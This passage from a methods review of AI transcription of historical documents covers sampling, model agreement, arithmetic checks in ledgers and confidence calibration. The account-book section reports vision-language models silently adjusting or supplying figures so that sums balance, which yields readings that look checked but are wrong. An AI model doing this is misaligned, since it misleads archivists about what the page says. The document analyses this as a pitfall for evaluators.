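Runs of seven characters did best, and the plain lexicon did nearly as well. Short runs failed, probably because almost any three letters occur somewhere in 206 million words. Multilingual BERT did better than RoBERTa, a similar model that the researchers had trained only on Latin. An archive could therefore use multilingual BERT without collecting Latin text to train it.

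The correlations are high partly because the recognisers varied so widely in accuracy. On the poems, the CER ran from 39.3% for a recogniser trained on 30 lines to 2.7% for the best one, and almost any sensible score can separate recognisers that far apart. The best five were within half a point of each other, and only three of the ten scores ranked the best recogniser first. On the letters by many writers, seven of the ten did. This matters little to an archive, which would lose almost no accuracy by choosing the wrong one of the best five.

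Turning a score into an error rate is harder. The token ratio explained 92% to 99% of the variation in CER, but the researchers fitted that relationship to error rates they already knew. An archive with no reference pages could tell which of two recognisers is better, but not whether the better one's CER is 3% or 13%.

The method suits long stretches of prose in a language with plenty of digital text and fairly stable spelling. Ströbel and colleagues did not test it on the German letters in the Bullinger correspondence. The spelling in those letters varies much more, and early modern German was not part of BERT's training text.

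### Fluent errors and language scores

That study used only specialised recognisers. There seems to be no direct test of these scores on vision-language models, and there are good reasons to expect the scores to work less well there.

In the earlier account-book example, the transcription with *Pa1d* and *fcr* has a token ratio of 80% against a lexicon that includes names and numbers, while the one with the wrong name and date has 100%. Old spelling causes the opposite problem. A perfect transcription of *I recd yr Letter, and am glad he is well* scores 80% against a modern lexicon that lacks *recd* and *yr*, while a modernised version with *received* and *your* scores 100%. A model that departs further from the page can therefore get a higher language score.

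The scrambled-text experiment by Karamolegkou and colleagues is an extreme case, because the correct transcription was nonsense and a low perplexity would have indicated failure. The scores are also little help in detecting missing or repeated text, because a model that skips a line or writes the same sentence forty times still produces ordinary words.

Some evidence is more favourable to lexicon scores. On printed English books, Vesalainen and colleagues found no clear difference between a vision-language model and a traditional recogniser in how often a wrong word was still a real word, so a lexicon would have caught a similar share of each system's errors. On the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues noticed that Surya-OCR often read unclear Spanish words as English ones, which a Spanish lexicon would flag. The scores can probably still detect pages where a model produced gibberish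 or the wrong language, but a high score for a vision-language model is weak evidence that the transcription is accurate.

Ströbel and colleagues also suggest using the scores to assemble a text from the best lines of several recognisers, but work on Arabic manuscripts gives some reason for caution. In *Beyond Recognition* (2026), a recogniser proposed up to 25 readings of each line, and always choosing the best one would have lowered the CER by 2.15 percentage points. A program trained to choose among them lowered it by only 0.08 points. A language model with a low perplexity on Arabic text did not reliably choose better readings either. A score that ranks recognisers well over hundreds of lines may help little with a single line, where the candidates differ by a letter or two and several make sense.

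### Transcribing a random sample

The most direct method is to pick pages at random, transcribe them and calculate the CER. It works for any document that somebody can read, and it gives an actual error rate. If *s* is the standard deviation of the CER between pages and *n* the number of pages, the 95% interval for the collection's mean is roughly

mean ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

Suppose an archive has run a model on 20,000 pages and transcribes 40 of them by hand to check it. If the mean CER is 6% and the standard deviation across pages is 8 points, the 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 8.5%. Halving its width would take 160 pages. The size of the collection hardly matters, so 40 pages would be about as informative for a collection of 200,000.

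The pages have to be chosen at random, because staff who pick typical-looking pages will probably leave out the stained and crowded ones. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) cites research in which annotators deferred to a model's suggestions, so whoever transcribes the sample should not see the model's output first. Even then, disagreements between readers, like the 2.6% in *ATHAAR*, limit the precision of the measurement.

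The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare failures. If the model gets stuck in a loop on 2% of the pages, the collection contains 400 such pages, but a sample of 40 pages would miss all of them 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). If each had a CER of 400%, they would add eight percentage points to the collection's mean. A program that compares the length of each output with the amount of writing on the page could find most of them without sampling.

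A sample can also under-represent some writers. More than 350 people wrote to Bullinger only once, while a few wrote hundreds of letters, so a random sample of lines will come mostly from the frequent correspondents. Before repairing the line divisions, Peer and colleagues tested three recognisers, which had CERs of 8.9% to 11.8% for frequent writers and 9.9% to 12.8% for infrequent ones. The gap is small here, but the archive would have to sample infrequent writers separately to measure it.

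Researchers who care mainly about names can check a sample of names instead of whole pages, which takes seconds per name. They can estimate how many of the transcribed names are right by checking names from the output against the images. To estimate how many names the model left out, they have to draw the sample from the images.

### Combining a sample with confidence scores

A few hundred reference pages can go further if the recogniser's confidence scores follow its error rate. Bubula, Baierer and colleagues (2025), in *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, tried this at the Berlin State Library on almost five million pages from about 47,000 works, dated 1456 to 2000. Nearly all of the material is printed. They took pages that had reference transcriptions and fitted a straight line:

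WER = *a* + *b* × mean word confidence

They fitted the line on 70% of the reference pages and tested it on the rest. The table gives R² for the test pages. R² is 1 if confidence predicts the WER perfectly and 0 if it does no better than assuming the average WER for every page.

| Recogniser | German prints (OCR-D project) | Belgian newspapers | Berlin State Library prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
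| Calamari | 0.51 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Eynollah | 0.19 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Kraken | 0.54 | 0.10 | not tested |

Confidence scores were a good guide to accuracy for Tesseract but almost useless for Kraken on the same newspapers. An archive cannot assume that they work for its own recogniser until it has checked them against some reference pages.

The same confidence level can also correspond to different error rates in different collections. In the fitted lines, a mean confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a WER of about 6% on the first two collections and 24% on the third, where the researchers used a different Tesseract model. An archive that used another project's line to estimate its own WER could be wrong by a factor of four.

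Bubula and colleagues then ran the third collection's Tesseract model on the five million pages. Mean word confidence rose from 0.67 for fifteenth-century works to 0.71 for the seventeenth century and 0.88 for the twentieth. These values would correspond to WERs of about 47%, 40% and 11% on the line fitted to the 348 Berlin reference pages. These estimates are rough, because 348 pages cannot represent five centuries and 215 genres, and the line's typical error for a single page is about five points. A library could still use them to decide which centuries to process again with a better recogniser.

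The method misses errors that the recogniser makes with high confidence. It is useful for handwriting-recognition and vision-language models only if their confidence scores track accuracy.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to have two models transcribe the same page and have a person check only the places where they differ. If the models make mistakes independently, at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, both will be wrong at the same place with probability *e*₁ × *e*₂, so two models that each misread 5% of the words would both misread only 0.25%. Even then, they will rarely make the same mistake, because most words can be misread in many ways.

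Yi built a procedure on this argument for French medical directories, which are printed. Two models extract the name, year, notes, address and opening hours from each entry. The program accepts the answers they agree on, and a person decides the rest. A second pair of models and another person do the same, and a reviewer settles any remaining differences. Yi tested this on a page from 1887 with 380 fields, pairing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick with Grok 4. The final WER was 0.3%, compared with 4% to 14% for the models individually.

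Two errors remained. One was in the name *Douvillé*, where three of the four models left out the accent. The other was in *Taibout*, which the printer had split after *Tai-* and three models read as *Taitbout*. Yi blames the print for both errors because the accent looks like a speck and the hyphen like a faded letter. But *Taibout* is part of the doctor's address in the directory, and the rue Taitbout is a real street in Paris, so prior knowledge of the street name may also have influenced the models.

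Two errors in 380 fields is an excellent result, but it is far more than we would expect if the models' errors were independent. Applying Yi's formula to the four models' word error rates gives an expected total of about 0.01 errors that get past both pairs. The reviewer could have caught the missing accent, because the two halves of the procedure had disagreed about that entry, but *Taitbout* passed every check.

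Yi then applied the procedure to 210 columns of text. The pairs agreed on 75% and 80% of the fields. After Yi dropped the 150 columns least suited to the models, they agreed on 86% and 88%. A person checked 60 of the accepted answers and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including web pages and digitised books. They therefore tend to predict similar words, and an unclear word can lead them all to the same wrong guess. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. On one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at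 random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for pairs of accurate models from different companies. As models improve and make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors may therefore be the same.

A transcription has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so agreement between two models should be stronger evidence that they are right. How much stronger depends on how many of one model's errors the other repeats. If a reviewer settles every disagreement correctly, only the errors the models share will remain. In the follow-up to Humphries and Leddy's test, for example, 33 of Gemini 3 Pro's 139 errors, or 24%, remained after a comparison with two other models. With an initial error rate of 5%, the same share would leave 1.2%, about five times the 0.25% expected if two models each had a 5% error rate and their errors were independent.

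Models of different kinds should share fewer errors. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) gives a small example. Six reference transcriptions in its test set were cut short or belonged to another sentence, but the transcriptions from both Gemini and UTRNet, a recogniser built for Urdu, matched the text in the image. However, a specialised recogniser is not always accurate enough to be worth pairing with another model. Yi tried pairing a vision-language model with traditional software and gave up because the software's output had too many errors.

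Voting helps less when the readings come from similar recognisers. In *Handwritten Text Recognition of Historical Manuscripts Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), eleven versions of one recogniser, each trained on differently altered images, had an average CER of 2.11%. Voting among them lowered it to 1.66%, which left about four-fifths of the errors. *Beyond Recognition* found that voting among one recogniser's candidate readings often reinforced their shared mistakes.

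Agreement between models can also be used to score whole pages. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared each transcription with another model's and treated a large difference as a sign of poor quality. On 1,000 mostly modern PDF pages that people had graded in four bands, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 48 to 51, compared with 36 to 40 for asking a model to grade the transcription directly. Agreement was much better than direct grading at identifying the worst pages (65 to 70, against 48 to 55) but no better overall at identifying the best, so it is more useful for finding bad transcriptions than for certifying good ones.

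Using the strongest available model's transcription as the reference for all the others distorts their scores. Kim and colleagues found that this overrates models weaker than the reference model, because shared errors count as correct. It also underrates stronger models, which lose credit wherever they are right and the reference is wrong. An archive that scored a new model against last year's transcriptions could therefore reject an improvement.

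### Checks inside the document

Some documents contain information that a reader can use to check the transcription. Account books are the best example, because the quantity times the price should equal the total. In October 2025, Humphries tried an unreleased version of Gemini 3 Pro on a daybook, or running record of sales, that a merchant's clerk in Albany kept in 1758. He describes the result in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*. One line reads:

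*To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1*

Merchants sold sugar in solid cones called loaves and priced it by weight. The price here is 1 shilling and 4 pence (16 pence) per pound, and the total is 19 shillings and 1 penny (229 pence). If the weight were 145 pounds, the total would be £9 13s 4d. Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14.3125 pounds, or 14 pounds and 5 ounces, so the digits must mean *14 5*. Gemini wrote "14 lb 5 oz", which is the correct interpretation but an error in a diplomatic transcription, because the units are not on the page.

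The unreleased version was available only at random times, and Humphries could not repeat the result with it. In November he asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret the page as well as transcribe it, as he reports in *The Sugar Loaf Test*. The model got the weight right in all 20 runs. The ledger had never been digitised, so the model could not have memorised the page.

GPT-5.1's attempt at the same line shows a weakness in the method. It read the weight as 15¼ pounds and the price as 1s 3d, with a note that it had inferred the weight from the price and the total. Humphries points out that the product does not match the total exactly, but 15¼ × 15 pence is 228.75 pence, only a quarter of a penny short of 229, and clerks rounded. Elsewhere on the page, three-quarters of a gallon of rum at 4s 6d a gallon comes to 40½ pence, and the clerk wrote 41. A check that allows for rounding would therefore accept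 GPT-5.1's line, although both the weight and the price are wrong.

A model that adjusts a number to make a sum work can produce a line that is consistent but false, or "correct" a mistake the clerk really made. A sum also can't confirm a transcription if the model supplied one of the numbers itself. In one entry, the clerk charged 2s 9d for half a gallon of cordial and gave no price per gallon. Gemini supplied 5s 6d by working back from the total, so multiplying that price by the quantity will always give the same total.

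Page and account totals strengthen the check by helping to show which figure was misread. If a line's quantity times its price does not equal its total, but that total fits the sum of the column, the misread figure is probably the quantity or the price. If the column is off by the same amount as the line, the misread figure is more likely the line total.

Earlier models could not use this. Humphries found that telling them to check the sums did not help and often made the transcription worse. By November 2026 a model could check the sums for a whole book. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, a post mainly about an anonymous sketchbook, Humphries (2026) describes giving GPT-6.2 Astra an 8,002-row transcription of the Albany firm's daybook and 353 page images. Over a few hours the model checked quantities, prices, subtotals and account totals against one another, went back to the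 images and edited the table. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had done the same task less thoroughly.

This is a large advance on reading one line correctly, but Humphries's description of the task does not include an error rate for the table before or after the edits. Some of the edits could be like GPT-5.1's, where the numbers balance but the reading is wrong. An archive could check for this by keeping the original table and comparing both versions of a random sample of changed rows with the images. Checking a sample of the unchanged rows would show what the model had missed.

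Tax rolls, census tables with totals, and inventories with values can be checked the same way. Sums cannot confirm a customer's name or the kind of goods, but other patterns sometimes can. Entries in an account book usually run in date order, so a payment dated 1734 between two from 1784 is almost certainly a misreading. If Mr Harlow has an account on ten other pages, a single Mr Barlow is worth rechecking, though he may have been a real person. Letters and diaries offer fewer checks of this kind.

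### Using cheap checks to choose the sample

Disagreement between models, low confidence and sums that fail all indicate where errors are likely, and an archive can use them to decide which pages to transcribe. Suppose that in the collection of 20,000 pages two models differ greatly on 2,000 pages and only slightly on the other 18,000. The archive transcribes 20 pages chosen at random from each group. The mean CER is 24% in the first group, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and 4% in the second, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

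0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 4% = 6%

The 95% interval is about 4.7% to 7.3%, roughly half as wide as the interval from 40 pages chosen at random from the whole collection. Without the groups, the archive would need to transcribe about 140 pages to get the same precision. The estimate is unbiased even if the two models share many errors, because the archive also transcribes pages on which they agreed. If disagreement predicted accuracy poorly, the interval would be wider.

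For rare languages and scripts, the easier checks are often unavailable. A rare language may not have enough digital text to build a lexicon, and only one model may be able to read the script. Even when several models agree, they may share the same error, since Kargaran and colleagues found that models tend to replace an unfamiliar script with a similar, better-known one. Unless the document contains sums or dates to check, the archive has to find someone who can read the script and have them check a random sample.

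## Confidence scores and whether they match accuracy

Many recognisers attach a confidence score to their output, usually a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the output is to be right. If only two or three people can read a script, such scores could save them time by letting them go straight to the doubtful words. This works only if low scores tend to fall on the words that are wrong. Scores match accuracy if, for example, 95 of every 100 words with a score of 0.95 are right. These are separate properties, and a recogniser can do well on one and badly on the other.

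### From token probabilities to a line score

Most confidence scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible character or token as it transcribes. Users generally want a score for a whole word, line or page, so a program has to combine these probabilities.

Duan and Guo (2026), in *HistoRAG*, define two scores for a line whose *n* tokens have the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

mean score = exp[(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

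minimum score = the smallest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

The mean score describes a typical token, and the minimum describes the least certain one. Multiplying all the token probabilities instead gives the model's probability for the whole line. The table compares these scores on two invented lines.

| Line | Mean score | Minimum score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
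| 60 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

The doubtful token in the shorter line might be the start of a surname. It barely lowers the mean score, because it is averaged with nineteen clear tokens, but it gives the line a low minimum. The product is low for both lines, since it falls with length even when every token is clear. The minimum also tends to fall with length. Duan and Guo note that a passage of several hundred characters almost always contains at least one token with a low probability.

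Duan and Guo's system answers questions about scanned local histories, and it uses the mean confidence score to decide whether a rare name is a misreading of a common one. One condition for merging the two is that every line with the rare name scored below 0.9, so a rare name that appears on even one high-scoring line stays separate. The books are printed, not handwritten, and they have not yet checked the scores against manual transcriptions.

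A token's probability also depends on the text the model has already written. Once a model has written *I remain your obedient*, it will give *servant* a very high probability, even if the page has a different word. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which deals with mathematical questions, describes a similar effect in models that reason before they answer. If the reasoning goes wrong, the model can still give the tokens of the wrong answer a high probability.

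Some errors, such as skipped lines, get no score because the model produces no tokens for them. A checker who looks only at low-scoring words will miss these errors. Other words score low only because the model gives similar probabilities to harmless variants, such as *Letter* and *letter*.

### Calibration

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the words into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

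ECE = Σ (words in group / all words) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a recogniser transcribes 1,000 words:

| Mean confidence | Words | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 700 | 644 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

ECE = 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.077

The recogniser's confidence differs from its accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. Here it is too high in every group, so the recogniser is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) alone would not show whether confidence is too high or too low, because it ignores the sign of each gap.

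A low ECE can also hide serious faults. Suppose a group of 500 words with a confidence of 0.9 contains 100 names, of which 70 are right, and 400 other words, of which 380 are right. The group's accuracy is exactly 90%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, yet 30% of the names are wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends separate results for each kind of document and for the most critical fields. It also recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong word and 0.01 for a right one. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score does not depend on how a researcher groups the words.

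The ECE is also unreliable in small tests. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model, whose true ECE is zero. With 15 confidence groups, its measured ECE still averaged about 0.04 on 715 pages and 0.09 on 171 manuscripts. If an archive scored only a few dozen transcribed lines as right or wrong, the ECE it measured would be mostly noise.

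### Ranking the errors first

A person checking a transcription mainly needs the wrong words to have lower scores than the right ones. If the recogniser in the example gave all 1,000 words a score of 0.839 (its overall accuracy), its ECE would be zero, but the scores would be useless for finding errors. Halving all the original scores would make the calibration terrible, but the scores would be just as useful to the checker because they would still rank the words in the same order.

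The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a given threshold, recall is the share of errors that the program flags, and precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong.

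Calibration matters when the checker has to decide whether to stop. In the example, someone who reads the 300 words in the two lower-confidence groups will find 105 of the 161 errors, or 65%, by reading only 30% of the text. If the score of 0.98 were accurate, the other 700 words would contain about 14 errors, but they contain 56.

### Doubtful tokens in Old Nepali

The recogniser in *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* had a CER of 4.9% on 310 test lines. To find doubtful tokens, the researchers divided the probability of the recogniser's second choice by that of its first and flagged any token with a ratio above 0.034. This threshold is sensitive enough that a token could be flagged even if its first choice had a probability of 96%.

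The recogniser got 941 tokens wrong, and the program flagged 236 of them. The published recall is 26.4%. The published precision is 36.3%, which implies about 650 flags in total, more than 400 of them false alarms. If roughly one token in twenty is wrong, as the CER suggests, a flagged token was about seven times as likely to be wrong as a random token.

The flags would help a checker find some errors quickly, but about three-quarters of the errors had no flag. For those tokens, the recogniser strongly preferred the wrong reading. The researchers chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. It is unclear how many more of each, because the researchers give results only for the threshold they chose.

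For 127 of the 236 flagged errors, the right token was among the recogniser's top three. Those 127 tokens are 13% of all the errors. A program could show the checker the three options, so that the checker only has to pick one. Most of the recogniser's mistakes were confusions between letters that look alike, such as *ya* and *pa*, and ten of the 80 characters accounted for 56% of the character errors. A list of those ten might be useful alongside the flags. The recogniser also left out tokens on some of the longest lines, and token scores can't flag these omissions.

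The test may be easier than real use. The researchers split the data by line, and lines from the same document appear in both the training and test sets. The results therefore don't show how well the flags would work for a scribe whose handwriting was not in the training data.

### Plot numbers in Bengali land records

The strongest result comes from a much larger project, described in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that reads land registers for a government office in Bangladesh. It extracts particular fields instead of transcribing the whole page. For index pages, these are the record number and a list of plot numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model on about 41,000 index pages and tested it on about 5,100 pages from 15 villages not in the training set.

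Munim and colleagues compared several ways of turning token probabilities into a confidence score. For whole index pages, the AUROC was 0.949 for the product, 0.946 for the minimum and 0.927 for the mean. The probability of the first token in a field had an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than chance, because a misread digit is often not the first one. They cite another study of document extraction in which the first token did better than the mean, so the best choice probably depends on the material.

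Their system uses the lowest field score on a page as the page's confidence score. If that score is at least 0.99, the page gets a quick check. Otherwise, a person reviews it field by field. The table shows the effect of other thresholds.

| Threshold | Pages given a quick check | Of these, fully right | Wrong pages sent to full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
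| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.99, only 19 of the 2,702 pages that got a quick check had an error, compared with about 27% of the pages sent to full review. Precision is therefore somewhat lower than in the Old Nepali study, but recall is 97% instead of 26%. The Bengali study flags pages rather than tokens, and a page with several wrong tokens needs only one flag, but the difference in recall is too large for that alone to explain. The Bengali model also had far more training data and mostly had to read digits.

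The results were worse for the owners' names and addresses, which are closer to ordinary historical text. These passages average about 150 characters, and the model transcribed 31% of them exactly. The minimum score still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.946, but only 0.6% of them reached 0.99. A threshold that suits short numbers can therefore reject nearly all longer passages, even with the same model and the same page.

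Accuracy also varied by village. In five of the 15 villages, fewer than 99% of the pages that got a quick check were entirely correct. Three of the five had fewer than 60 such pages, so some of the variation may be chance. The share of pages that got a quick check ranged from 17% to 88%. Munim and colleagues advise starting a new village with a stricter threshold and checking a sample of the pages that pass. All the villages are in one district, and the same clerks may have written registers for several of them, so the handwriting was probably not entirely new to the model.

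### Looking for GPT-4o's errors

Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, tried to locate errors by GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. The material was printed: twelve pages from mathematical papers, each at three image resolutions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy *H* is 0.08 bits if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.97 bits if it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. OpenAI's service returned only the most probable tokens, so Kaltchenko requested the top five or ten and treated all the rest as a single token. This grouping can make the calculated entropy too low but never too high.

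Kaltchenko then averaged the entropy over every run of ten tokens and highlighted the three runs with the highest averages on each page. Averaging makes sense for a garbled equation, where several neighbouring tokens are uncertain, but is less suited to a single misread letter. One token at 0.97 bits and nine at 0.08 average only 0.17 bits, which a run of mildly uncertain punctuation could easily exceed.

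Kaltchenko reports that the vast majority of errors fell within the highlighted text, but the evidence for this is weak. Three students looked for errors in a display that already highlighted the suspect passages, and they reported skipping the parts with low entropy. They may have missed errors outside the highlighting, which would make the method look better than it was. Kaltchenko presents the work as a proof of concept and gives no precision or recall. A fair test would have the students mark all the errors before they saw any highlighting.

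### When test pages come from familiar manuscripts

Naryzhnyi and colleagues trained a program to sort pages of medieval Hebrew manuscripts into 14 types of script, such as Italian cursive, not to transcribe them. Their work is relevant here because they measured its calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar manuscripts.

The dataset had 715 pages from 171 manuscripts. The program classifies small square patches of a page and averages the results. One test used a random split of the pages, so nearly every manuscript had pages in both the training and the test set. This is data leakage, in which the training data contains information about the test that would not be available in real use. The other test held out whole manuscripts.

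| | Manuscripts also in training | Unseen manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Patches classified correctly | 89.6% | 43.0% |
| Pages classified correctly | 97.2% | 54.1% |
| Mean confidence for a page | 92% | 70% |
| ECE for patches | 0.065 | 0.444 |

The program's confidence scores were slightly too low for whole pages from familiar manuscripts but far too high for unseen manuscripts. About 60% of the patches from unseen manuscripts fell in the highest confidence group, with a mean confidence of 0.99, but the program was right on only 54% of the patches in that group.

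This is partly because the program had learned to recognise individual manuscripts. On patches that seemed to contain no writing, it was right 73% of the time for familiar manuscripts and 25% for unseen ones, so it must have used the parchment or the photography. But on whole pages, the accuracy gap between familiar and unseen manuscripts was still 39 points after the researchers reduced the images to pure black and white, so the background was not the only clue.

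The effect is probably smaller in transcription. A manuscript's type of script is usually the same on every page, so a model can infer it from the parchment, but it cannot infer the next word that way. A recogniser can still learn the scribe's letter forms and vocabulary, and the editors' conventions, from other pages of the same manuscript, so its confidence on test pages from that manuscript may look better calibrated than it would be on other manuscripts.

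The scores were still somewhat useful for ranking pages. On unseen manuscripts, 67% of the pages in the half with higher confidence scores were right, against 41% in the other half. Someone who checked only the lower-confidence half would find about 64% of the wrong pages, compared with 50% for a random half.

### Correcting overconfidence

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. Naryzhnyi and colleagues chose the number using one group of unseen manuscripts and tested it on others. The expected calibration error (ECE) for patches fell from 0.444 to 0.064. Whole pages showed no significant improvement, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Its mean confidence was 44%, although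 54% of its answers were right. A correction that works for one unit, such as a word, may therefore fail for another, such as a line.

Training on an expert's graded judgements helped more at page level. A palaeographer had rated how closely each manuscript's script resembled several types, instead of choosing one. Programs trained on these judgements had a page ECE of 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the original, with no clear change in accuracy. A similar approach in transcription would need references that record alternative readings of doubtful letters, and few do. Temperature scaling also needs transcribed pages from manuscripts the model has not seen, which are hard to get for a rare script.

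### Errors that do not raise the uncertainty

Poor images can cause the same kind of failure. In *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained a model to estimate when a page was written and how uncertain that estimate was. Dating is also a related task, not transcription. The study used images from three medieval manuscripts and tested the model on versions damaged in various ways.

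| Image | Mean error | Mean uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 5.4 years | 21.3 years |
| Mild blur | 19.5 years | 33.7 years |
| Strong blur | 92.6 years | 66.3 years |
| Strong JPEG compression | 62.6 years | 33.3 years |
| Impulse noise (random corrupted pixels) | over 200 years | no matching rise |

Uncertainty rose as blur and compression made images worse, and Chodavarapu calls it a reliable guide to image quality in those cases. But the increase was not in proportion to the error. Under strong compression, the error rose almost twelvefold, while the uncertainty rose by only about half. With impulse noise, the uncertainty gave no useful warning.

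On a type of script absent from training, the dating error exceeded 300 years, and the part of the uncertainty meant to detect unfamiliar material did not rise sharply. Because there were only three manuscripts, the model may have learned little more than how to tell them apart.

An overall correlation can make such a model look more useful than it is. One component of the uncertainty had a correlation of 0.73 with the error across all test images. The correlation was 0.87 within one manuscript but slightly below zero within each of the other two, where the score did not help to find the worst estimates. Similarly, a recogniser tested on several hands at once could produce scores that separate easy hands from hard ones but do not pick out the wrong words within a page.

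### Is confidence least reliable on unfamiliar material?

The clearest evidence on calibration comes from script classification and dating, where each page gets a single answer. On unseen Hebrew manuscripts, mean confidence fell from 92% to 70%, but accuracy fell about twice as much.

*On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* (2024) describes tests of eight kinds of specialised recogniser, each trained on one collection at a time and tested on others. The average character error rate (CER) was 5% to 10% on the collection a recogniser had trained on and 37% to 54% on unfamiliar ones, even with the best choice of training collection. On unfamiliar collections, the expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be higher where the text differed more from the training text. Recognisers that were poorly calibrated on their own collection also tended to be poorly calibrated on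 others. Both correlations were only moderate, and the recognisers are small by current standards.

The evidence for using confidence scores to rank likely errors is more encouraging. The Bengali scores were useful for this even in unseen villages, although the forms and the district were the same. The Hebrew scores were less useful. An archive with a new collection can therefore reasonably use confidence to decide what to check first, but should not use it to estimate how many errors remain. It also should not borrow a threshold from another project, because Bubula and colleagues found that error rates can differ widely at the same mean confidence.

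A small test can show whether low confidence scores help locate errors. Suppose ten transcribed pages contain 2,000 words, of which the model got 100 wrong. If 70 of those errors are among the 400 words with the lowest scores, a checker could find most of the errors by reading a fifth of the text. The uncertainty on that 70% would be about nine percentage points either way if the errors were independent, and more in practice because errors cluster on difficult pages. Even this rough estimate would be enough to show that the scores are useful, since a random fifth of the words would contain only about 20% of the errors.

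### Which models provide token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read its token probabilities, but the company behind a commercial model decides whether users can see them. Kaltchenko wrote in April 2025 that most commercial services, including the one for GPT-4o, returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It is unclear which of the leading models of late 2026 provide them, so an archive should check before it builds a procedure around them.

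There is also little evidence on how reliable the strongest models' confidence scores would be. Munim and colleagues measured the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not their confidence. Scores may also be misleading for models that reason at length before they transcribe. If a model decides how to read a doubtful word during its reasoning and then copies that reading into the transcription, the word's tokens in the transcription may have probabilities close to 1 even if the reading was very uncertain.

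If token probabilities are unavailable, a user can run the model several times and look for words that change. This only works with a setting that lets the output vary. In Humphries and Leddy's ten runs at a temperature of zero, Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions were almost identical, so most of its errors would have appeared every time. A user can also ask the model to mark uncertain words.

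## Models that state their doubts

A person transcribing a damaged page can record doubts along with the text. If a model could do this reliably, an archive would not need its token probabilities, because the transcription would show which words to check.

### How editors mark doubt

Scholars who edit inscriptions and papyri usually follow the Leiden conventions, which date from the 1930s. The editor puts a dot under a doubtful letter and square brackets around lost letters that they have restored. Digital editions often use the Text Encoding Initiative's standard, which has separate tags for unclear text, gaps and words supplied by the editor. Editors of letters and account books tend to use simpler marks, as in this invented line:

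*Paid Mr [Harlow?] for 12 barr[els] on 3 [illegible] 1784*

Here the editor can see the name but is not sure of it. A hole has removed the end of *barrels*, and the editor has supplied the missing letters because nothing else fits. A blot covers the month, and the editor has not guessed it.

To match this line, a model would have to find all three places, put each bracket at the right letter and leave the other words unmarked. It would also have to distinguish faint ink from missing ink, and a safe completion from a guess.

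Ordinary error rates do not measure this skill well. Suppose a model returns *Paid Mr Harlow for 12 barrels on 3 May 1784*, with no marks of doubt. Its character error rate (CER) is 16/56, or 28.6%, against the editor's line as it stands. If the scoring program first deletes the brackets, the question mark and the word *illegible*, the CER falls to 4/39, or 10.3%, all of it from the model's guess at the month. This score does not reflect the editor's doubt about the name.

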